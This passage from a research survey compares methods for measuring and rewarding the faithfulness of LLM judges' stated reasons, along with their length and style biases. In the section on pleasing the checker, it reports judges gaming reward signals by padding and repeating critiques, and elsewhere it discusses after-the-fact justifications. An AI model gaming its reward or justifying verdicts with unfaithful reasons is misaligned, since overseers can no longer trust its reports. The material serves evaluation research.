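In another published example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Response 1 suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers, who may have called himself "mesmerized". The checklist has three criticisms of Response 1: it gives no evidence for the remark about Howe, doesn't directly refute the user's claim, and includes an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. In the published comments, one annotator makes two of these points, another makes one, and the third makes at most one. The checklist was drawn from the annotators' own comments, yet they would average at most 0.44 on it, while GPT-5 scored 1.

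A single example can't establish the typical human score, but it shows the ceiling may be far below 1. Wang and colleagues could estimate the typical human score by building each checklist from two annotators' comments and scoring the third annotator against it. Their limit of five reasons per judge also lowers the ceiling, since a judge can match at most five points on a checklist of seven. The limit probably matters less, because the average checklist has 4.4 points.

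The Thatcher example also shows how a valid reason can go unrewarded. GPT-5 mentioned Douglas Hurd, the minister the user probably had in mind, but got no credit because he wasn't on the checklist. An annotator had also mentioned him, but GPT-5 left that comment out as extraneous when it wrote the checklist. Extra reasons don't lower the score, whether they are true or false, so a judge that makes all three checklist points and invents two more faults still scores 1.

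### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

Lai and colleagues replace the checklist with a yes-or-no decision. Gemini 3 Pro reads the reference rationale, picks out the factors that decided the choice, and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. A vague or invented reason fails. Spurious correctness, S, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails this check. If A is the judge's accuracy, the fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

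F = A · (1 − S).

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B judges 74.1% of pairs correctly, but 40.0% of those correct verdicts are spurious, which leaves a fidelity score of 44.5%. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate, at 74.7%, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts are spurious, so its fidelity score is only 30.6%. The table gives the HelpSteer3 results, in percent, for these and several other judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Fidelity score |
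|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| RRM 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

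Accuracy varies by less than 7 points across these judges, and fidelity by 43. Lai and colleagues observe that models which reason at length before answering have fewer spurious verdicts. That holds for GPT-5 and Claude, but DeepSeek-V3.2 has more in its thinking mode on all three of their benchmarks (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3). The two judges at the bottom of the table started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so they may explain verdicts partly as it does.

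### Gemini as author, grader and contestant

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references after seeing the labels, and it also graded the matches. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. On the human votes in PPE, however, its fidelity score was 61.6, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.7), because its verdicts agreed with people less often. When its verdicts did agree, its reasons almost always matched the references it had written.

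Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Measured against the human decisions, Gemini's F1 score was 0.90. If about 60% of the rationales really matched, that score corresponds to around seven disagreements in 53 cases. That error rate wouldn't affect the gap between RRM and GPT-5, but it makes differences of a few points between frontier models hard to trust. Other graders also differ from Gemini on individual cases. GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that agreed with Gemini best, had an F1 score of 0.835 on HelpSteer3.

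The human check covers only the comparison of two texts, not the quality of the references. Where a dataset has only labels, Gemini is instructed to explain why the labelled response is better, and to cite tone, brevity or formatting if the responses don't differ materially. A reference can therefore consist of the superficial reasons that the measure is supposed to catch. For HelpSteer3, Gemini is instructed to side with annotators who point to objective errors over those who care about tone or style, so a judge that cites tone may fail even if an annotator chose the response for that reason.

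Strong models usually match the references, but they could share habits that people lack. Grading one annotator's comments against a reference built from the other annotators' comments would test this. It would also provide the human ceiling missing from both papers.

### Why the two papers rate frontier models so differently

Both papers use HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues find that the best models recover about 40% of the human points, while Lai and colleagues find that 94.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct verdicts have matching reasons. Both results can hold for the same judgments. If a checklist has four points and a judge finds the decisive factual error and half of one minor point, its consistency is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.375. The judge would probably still pass Lai and colleagues' check, which requires only the decisive factors.

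Several other differences widen the gap. The checklists include minor faults, some of them in the winning response, whereas a reference rationale is a single argument for the winner. MetaJudge receives at most five short reasons, while Gemini receives the whole judgment. Consistency is averaged over all pairs, including those the judge got wrong, but the 94.4% covers only correct verdicts. Gemini is also grading itself, which favors a higher score. Researchers would have to score the same set of judgments by both methods to find out how much each difference contributes.

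Consistency is suited to checking whether a judge notices everything an annotator would, while fidelity is closer to measuring whether the judge identified the main reason.

### How outcome-only training changes the reasons

Both teams trained judges by rewarding only the verdict, and assessed the judges' reasons before and after training. The first three rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Lai and colleagues.

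| Measure | Before | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% |
| Spurious correctness, 14B judge, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| – RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| – PPE, human preferences | 36.9% | 45.7% |
| Spurious correctness, 8B judge, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% |
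| – RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| – PPE, human preferences | 45.2% | 47.4% |

Outcome-only training raised the 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but lowered the fidelity score of its reasons from 44.5% to 40.1%. The 8B judge's reasons barely changed, so outcome-only training doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse.

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the judge's individual reasons into types. Before training, most reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After training, more were general statements like "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". More also concerned only style or could not be checked against the responses. Wang and colleagues argue that careful checking takes effort and earns little additional reward, so the judge learns easier cues that pick the winner about as often.

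Some of the fall in consistency may come from changes in wording. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors in the checklists. A judge that switches from "A exceeds the limit" to "B stays within the limit" still describes the same difference but may lose credit, even though equivalent statements should match under the matching instructions. Lai and colleagues' references cover strengths as well as weaknesses, so their measure is less open to this problem, and it also worsened for the larger judge. The two teams used different reinforcement learning algorithms and different graders, and together their results are fairly good evidence that rewarding only the verdict can degrade a judge's reasons. Both teams prevented the decline by rewarding the reasons too.

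Wang and colleagues take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. This explanation is plausible, but a judge could write the same text after a real comparison.

### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging the Justification* that matching a reference doesn't establish that a rationale is valid. A rationale can resemble the reference but depend on a false claim, or differ from it and still be right. Their method, DeCert, scores a rationale from 0 to 1 on three properties, using a preference label but no reference rationale.

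To measure soundness, one model splits the rationale into claims and records which claims depend on others. A second model scores each claim against the evidence it cites and each inference against its premises. A claim's final score is the lowest score in the chain that leads to it. If "respiration consumes oxygen" scores 0.9 and the step to "so Response 2 is less accurate" scores 0.8, the conclusion scores 0.8.

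Coverage is the weighted share of the important differences between the responses that the judge's sound claims address. A model that has not seen the judgment lists these differences and gives each a weight.

Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion k has a weight ω, fixed in advance, and a comparison value d between −1 and 1, where positive values favour the response the judge chose. The verified claims narrow d to a range. The score uses the least favourable values in those ranges:

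decision support = (1 + min Σ ωₖdₖ) / 2.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and formatting has a weight of 0.3. A judge shows that the shorter oxygen list is clearly more accurate, which narrows the accuracy score to between 0.5 and 1. The judge doesn't mention formatting, so that score could still be anywhere from −1 to 1. The lowest possible weighted total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.05, so decision support is 0.525. Any value above 0.5 means the verdict holds even if everything the judge left out favours the other response.

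If the judge writes only "Response 1 is shorter", soundness is 1 because the statement is true. Neither criterion has been narrowed, so the minimum is −1 and decision support is 0. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a true but irrelevant reason still gets 0 overall.

DeCert replaces the reference with several models' opinions about what matters and what is true. The list of important differences acts much like a reference, and if it omits respiration, a judge that catches the error loses credit for coverage. Choosing different criteria and weights could also reverse which rationales look sufficient. DeCert can detect an argument that doesn't support its conclusion, but a judge might write a sound argument for a response it chose for other reasons.

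### Whether the reasons cause the verdict

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. The same limitation applies to MetaJudge, the fidelity score and DeCert, so researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the verdict changes.

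#### Removing the reasons

The simplest change is to have the judge give its verdict immediately, without first writing an explanation. In the consistency tests described earlier, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, this made Qwen3-30B's results 52% worse on hard comparisons, so writing an explanation affects some judges' verdicts. But the test doesn't show which reason mattered, or whether the judge just benefited from working something out. *CRoS* (2026), which covers reasoning in general, makes the related criticism that removing steps also removes information, so a changed answer may reflect only the lost information.

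#### Changing labels and responses

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how source labels affect a judge's verdict. The researchers showed five open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters two paraphrases of the same summary, one labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program. They had deliberately swapped the labels, and they corrected them after the judge chose. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. An explanation that mentions only the summaries' clarity or accuracy would omit the effect of the labels.

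One prompt made the judges write notes with quotations first and then decide from those notes alone, which cut the rate of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. These judges also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, which left fewer preferences to overturn. Ties are probably not the whole explanation, because a prompt that listed criteria but did not make the judges decide from notes written beforehand produced nearly as many ties, and its verdicts still changed in 76% to 82% of cases.

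Tapwal and colleagues also report that even when the verdict stayed the same, explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to accept as stated because, under the paper's formula, the two explanations would need a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is very unlikely for two short texts about the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they describe stability under such cues as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

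Researchers can also test a reason by changing the response feature it cites. If a judge says it rejected the longer oxygen list because the list included respiration, researchers can replace that item with a correct one of the same length and ask the judge again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies this idea to explanations of a reward model's scores. It removes the cited feature from the higher-scoring response, adds it to the lower-scoring one, and checks whether the scores move in the predicted directions. If they do, that supports the explanation by suggesting that the reward model is sensitive to the feature, but a different feature may have had more influence on the original score.

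A related experiment casts doubt on whether a judge's stated reasons support its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes 493 pairs of judgments based on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Within each pair, the conversation and scoring criterion stayed the same, but the response was edited to fail the criterion instead of meeting it, or the reverse. The judge's verdict reversed in only 37.7% of pairs. Some edits may not have changed whether the response met the criterion, but if most did, the judge was often relying on something other than the content it was supposed to assess.

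#### Swapping the reasoning itself

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to exchanging one set of reasons for another. Its judge reasons in a sequence of internal vectors instead of words. On 398 pairs, changing the rubric shifted the log-odds of the intended response by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 99%. The researchers then took the vectors the judge had produced under a changed rubric and replayed them under the original one. The preference information carried over, even though the visible rubric was the same in every case. The vectors therefore influence the verdict, but they can carry information that written sentences don't express, so the result may not apply to reasons in ordinary language.

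A researcher could run the equivalent experiment on an ordinary judge by editing its written reasons, deleting any statement of the winner, and letting the judge complete its verdict. For the oxygen pair, one edit could introduce the false claim that respiration releases oxygen, and another could reword the original sentence without changing its meaning. If only the false claim changed the verdict, the verdict would depend on what the reason says. Even then, the judge's original verdict might have been fixed before it wrote anything, and the reasons generated to fit.

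In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for where in a model the verdict forms. They edited the activations (the numbers passed between layers) of 41 open judges at the position where each gives its verdict. Edits could reverse the verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable from the activations only at about 91%. The experiment covers only the step that produces the verdict, not the text before it, so it doesn't show that judges decide before they write.

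Mukherjee and Sitaram's other main result is more relevant to written reasons. On LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge can therefore contain information that points to the right answer and still give the wrong one. In principle, it could write a correct reason from that information while its verdict follows length. They caution that finding information in a model, or changing its verdict by editing activations, doesn't prove that the judge used that information when it decided.

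#### Evidence from reasoning models

More researchers have edited written reasoning in models that solve problems than in judges. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports deleting one sentence at a time from models' reasoning on sentiment classification and mathematics. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary to the answer, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. Reasoning can still affect the answer when few of its sentences are individually necessary. If a judge gives two good reasons and either would be enough, deleting one doesn't change the verdict, even though both contributed.

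Other experiments suggest that outcome rewards don't make reasoning more faithful. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning and tests whether the model responds to it coherently. Supervised fine-tuning preserved or slightly improved faithfulness on this test, but adding reinforcement learning with outcome rewards consistently lowered it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that such training can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning more important to the answer. Judges trained only on verdicts receive the same kind of reward, so they may have the same weakness. They may be more prone to it, because a judge can often guess the better of two responses without reasoning, while the answer to a mathematics problem is much harder to guess.

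## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If a judge's reasons can get worse when training rewards only its verdicts, an obvious remedy is to reward the reasons too. Two teams published ways to do this in February 2026. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba score the judge's reasons against a checklist of human reasons, while Lai and colleagues have a second model accept or reject the judge's rationale as a whole. Both teams compare their results with the outcome-only judges described above.

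### Average precision as a reward

As in the consistency measure, the Alibaba judge ranks its reasons by importance, and a second model matches them one to one with the human checklist. The score for the reasons is average precision, which comes from information retrieval, where it measures how close to the top a search engine places relevant results. If the checklist has n reasons, the score is

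(1/n) · Σ P@k,

where the sum covers only the positions k that hold a matched reason, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match.

Suppose the checklist has four human reasons. If a judge's first, third and fourth reasons match ones on the list, its score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If the matches come third, fourth and fifth instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36. Both judges found three of the four human reasons, but the second put two unmatched ones first. The checklist doesn't rank the human reasons, so a judge gets the same credit whether it opens with a minor complaint or the decisive error.

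The final reward, which Wang and colleagues call a hybrid reward, is this score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a group has three correct verdicts, with reason scores of 0.60, 0.36 and 0, and one wrong verdict. The GRPO advantages are +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training therefore discourages a correct verdict with no matching reasons as strongly as a wrong verdict.

### Effects on the judge

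Wang and colleagues turned the reasons people gave in HelpSteer3 into checklists and trained two judges from Qwen3 models. During training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the judges' reasons against the checklists.

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
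| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the 14B judge got about 32 more right and the 30B judge about 22 more. The first gain is clearly larger than the sampling error, and the second probably is too. The 30B judge's score on JudgeBench's code questions rose from 76.2 to 95.2, a difference of only about eight pairs.

Both rewards produced judges that picked the winner about equally often on the training data, so the hybrid reward's advantage appeared only on new data. One explanation is that the hybrid reward trained the judge to check responses properly, while the outcome-only judge learned shortcuts specific to HelpSteer3. Another is that the hybrid reward makes more use of easy pairs. When all eight assessments of a pair reach the right verdict, outcome-only training gets no signal from them, but the hybrid reward can still score some higher than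 others. If each verdict independently had a 90% chance of being right, all eight would be right for 43% of pairs. A control that graded reasons on how specific they were, without using the human checklist, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The judge's reasons improved much more on familiar data. Consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.251 to 0.372, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. On the 207 creative-writing pairs from other annotators, consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253, which could easily be due to chance. The judge may mostly have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

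The share of reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other fell from 17.8% before training to 0.05% afterward. This drop is less impressive than it looks because the checklists contain only problems and errors, so training the judge to match them gives it little reward for praise.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, so they consider both parts of the reward essential. This failure also bears on faithfulness, because a judge can evidently learn to write reasons that match human ones without basing its verdict on them. The hybrid reward requires both the reasons and the verdict to be right, but it doesn't require the verdict to follow from the reasons.

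### R-Align

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, rewards a judge only when its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for the training data, but using it to check every assessment would have been too expensive, so GPT-OSS-120B did the checking.

The table compares R-Align with outcome-only training. All figures are percentages, and "spurious" means the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail Gemini's check.

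| Judge | Reward | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 spurious | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 25.9 |
| 8B | R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 89.8 | 21.7 |
| 14B | Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 |
| 14B | R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 |

The reasons improved in every case, but accuracy rose by less than a point, except for the 14B judge on RewardBench 2. On the human votes in PPE, accuracy didn't improve. Even after R-Align, 29% of the 14B judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had reasons that failed the check.

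### Effects on trained policies

Wang and colleagues used each of their two 30B judges to train a policy of the same size for 90 steps. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 41.1 before training, 62.0 after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1 after training with the hybrid judge. On the hard prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6, 19.1 and 21.2, and the confidence intervals of the two trained policies overlap.

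They attribute the creative-writing gain to prompts with required elements or strict word limits, where a judge has to check the details. The hybrid reward barely raised consistency above its starting level on creative writing. But outcome-only training made consistency much worse, so the hybrid judge still gave considerably better reasons than the outcome-only judge.

Lai and colleagues trained policies from Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each response with one from another model, and the policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. The table shows five of their eight benchmarks, with the average over all eight.

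| Judge that trained the policy | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2 | MultiChallenge | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 64.8 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
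| 14B, untrained | 64.1 | 50.5 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 64.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align beat outcome-only training by about two points on average with both judges. Part of the 8B gain comes from avoiding harm, because the outcome-only judge produced a slightly worse policy than the untrained judge did. About two-thirds of that gain comes from two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench.

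The gains were also uneven. With the 8B judge, R-Align lowered the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 30.3 to 26.9, below the starting policy's 32.0. MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, fell from 55.0 to 51.7. Neither score fell with the 14B judge. AIME 2025 has only 30 mathematics problems, so the 5.9-point gain with the 8B judge amounts to about two problems. The policy still scored lower on AIME than before training.

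Lai and colleagues report that a judge's fidelity score predicts the quality of the policy it trains much better than the judge's accuracy does. Across seven judges, the correlations with average policy score are 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark. But much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but trained a poor policy. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.8 to 0.9 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.8 for accuracy. Fidelity still looks like the better predictor, but six policies are too few to be confident.

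### Making human reasons go further

Both methods need a reference for every training pair. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which a different Alibaba team published in January 2026, describes a way to use pairs that have only a label. Its method, RM-NLHF, uses GPT-5-mini to pick out the core arguments in the human's and the judge's critiques and measure their overlap as an F1 score. An assessment with the right verdict gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus λ (at most 1) if the F1 score is above 0.5.

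| Assessment | Hybrid reward | R-Align | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good match with the reference | Up to 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, no match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, any reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RM-NLHF still favours a correct verdict when none of the reasons match. This makes it less sensitive to valid reasons missing from the references, but it also still rewards lucky guesses.

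Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs have human critiques. For the rest, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the reward. It learns from the pairs with critiques, and training updates it continually because the judge's writing changes. Rewarding reasons only where critiques exist is simpler, but it did worse than outcome-only training on all pairs. RM-NLHF attributes this to conflicting rewards on the two kinds of data.

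The reported benefit for the 7B judge is too large. The paper gives an average of 64.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 without any reward for reasons. But the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. A policy trained with this judge also beat one trained with the outcome-only judge, winning 52% of comparisons and losing 39% on average across four referee models. Its lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro to less than 6 with Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3-Max.

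### A later comparison

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with smaller judges. Its dataset had 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for matching human reasons (Wang and colleagues) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
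| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither earlier method clearly beat outcome-only training, and the policies showed a similar pattern. On creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 19.2 when trained with an outcome-only judge, 18.9 with the method of Wang and colleagues, and 19.7 with RM-NLHF.

This result is weaker evidence than a failed replication. Wang and colleagues' method could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, and with Qwen3-4B it still matched outcome-only training on five times as many pairs. The judges were also smaller than those in the original experiment, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But the result suggests that rewarding human-like reasons doesn't automatically produce better verdicts.

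EnGRICH trains a model to write a short rubric for each pair, listing the points a good critique should make. A second model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An assessment that covers two of four points, misses one and misstates one scores 0.57. If the judge leaves out the misstated point instead, the score rises to 0.67, so omitting a point lowers the score less than misstating it. As in RM-NLHF, the score is a bonus for correct verdicts. When every assessment of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the rubric, without being told which response won. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original and the judge can learn from it.

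The rubric writer first learns from human critiques. It then earns reward when its rubrics score assessments with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. When Li and colleagues skipped this second stage, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7, slightly below outcome-only training. On label-only pairs, the second stage depends entirely on the preference label, so a rubric can do well by listing points that favour the winner, whether or not a person would have mentioned them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the labels more effectively rather than from human reasons.

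More human critiques did help, though. Li and colleagues used the same 60,000 pairs throughout and raised the number with human critiques in steps from zero to 12,000. The judge's verdicts and critiques both improved as that number grew.

### Dependence on annotators and stronger models

Models seem to check reasons more accurately when they can see human ones. The RM-NLHF team labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and asked several models to do the same. Without a human critique for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%. When the models compared the core arguments with those in a human critique, these figures rose to 92% and 86%, though the sample is small.

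All four methods take their human-written reasons from HelpSteer3, so they all reflect its guidelines and its annotators' habits. The RM-NLHF paper warns that these critiques may not transfer to populations with different preferences. A developer training a judge for another culture or a specialist field would probably need to collect new critiques.

R-Align avoids much of this annotation by using Gemini's rationales, but the judge may be learning from Gemini as well as from the labels. Although the judge never reads Gemini's rationales, it gets feedback thousands of times on whether its reasons agree with those of this much stronger model. The outcome-only judge gets no such feedback. Lai and colleagues could test how much this matters by training another judge to imitate Gemini's rationales directly. Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence for the value of human reasons, because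 people supplied the content of the checklists and the model that did the matching was no larger than their bigger judge.

### Learning to please the checker

A judge can also raise the score for its reasons without judging any better, and this happened twice in the RM-NLHF work. The first reward was for recall, the share of points made by humans that the judge also mentions. The judge learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

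The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched points. Late in long training runs, the judge began repeating identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell.

A judge could earn the bonus by repeating a point. Suppose the human critique has two core points and the judge makes two, one of which matches. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and there is no bonus. If the judge writes the matching point five times and the checker counts every copy, precision rises to 5/6 and F1 to 0.63, which earns the bonus. In response, the team instructed the checker to look for repeated arguments first.

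Wang and colleagues match reasons one to one, which blocks this trick because extra copies of a reason can't match anything new. But average precision doesn't penalise unmatched reasons at the end of a list, so the judge can keep guessing. In the earlier example, a judge with a score of 0.60 would raise it to 0.65 by matching the fourth human reason at position 20. The incentive is much weaker than with recall, which would rise from 0.75 to 1. Wang and colleagues applied the five-reason limit when they measured consistency, though not during training, so longer lists can't explain the improvement.

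EnGRICH's score has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover claims the judge makes beyond the points in the rubric. R-Align's checker is supposed to reject invented faults, but it can easily miss plausible ones.

Both February teams measured the final reasons with a different model from the one that checked them in training. Wang and colleagues switched from Qwen to DeepSeek-R1, and Lai and colleagues from GPT-OSS-120B to Gemini. The judges therefore learned more than the quirks of one checker. They could still have learned a style that most language models accept, especially in R-Align, where Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing.

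In RM-NLHF, the reward for reasons rose while accuracy on new pairs fell, and developers can watch for this pattern. Doing so wouldn't reveal a judge that picks the right winner but adds false criticisms that the checker ignores. To find those criticisms, people would have to compare a sample of the judge's claims with the responses.

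## Effects on length and style biases

Finding a false claim in a response takes knowledge, but any model can detect which of two responses is longer or has more bullet points. A reward model has a length bias if adding or removing words changes its score without changing how useful the response is. It has a style bias if changing the formatting, layout or tone has the same effect.

A preference for longer responses can be legitimate, such as when a beginner needs steps that an expert would skip. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a verdict as f(Q, Z, C), where Q is how well each response does the task, Z covers irrelevant features such as length and tone, and C is the context around the responses. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdicts while Q stays the same. A judge that accepts a fluent explanation of why the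 square root of 36 is 7 has misjudged Q, which Zhou and colleagues count as an error rather than a bias.

### Measuring length bias

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses the simplest measure of length bias, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses. A positive correlation may be harmless, because the longer responses in a test set may be better. A biased judge can also produce a correlation near zero by overrating long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

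*PRIMEAPE* (2026) instead measures judges' length bias relative to human annotators, so it misses any bias they share. GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than the annotators', while Phi-4-mini's was 2.0 points weaker. When annotators called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Length bias isn't confined to the least valid judges, since leaving out the bottom three raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

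Researchers can also edit a response without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on padded responses. A score of zero was neutral, and a positive score meant the judge favoured the longer response. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. In a second set of pairs, the shorter response was a truncated version that lacked something useful, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore favoured longer responses when the extra length added useful detail, but not when it was padding.

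### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style independently. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response does.

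In one example, a scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct sentence then has a 46% chance of being preferred to the longer, wrong one.

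The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models tested in 2024.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 34.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

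Skywork had the best overall average but scored below chance on the Hard pairs. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy because it favored plainer responses. A model that always picked the plainer response would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy, so the gap between the two scores measures bias better than Hard accuracy alone. The same problem affects a test set in *BiasReducer* (2026), which keeps only pairs where people preferred the response that was shorter and no more heavily formatted, so a model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right.

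Nemotron predicts separate scores for correctness and verbosity, much like the ratings in HelpSteer. Its gap is smaller than Skywork's, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers in mathematics and code overlapped heavily, so giving a quality its own score doesn't ensure that the model can detect it.

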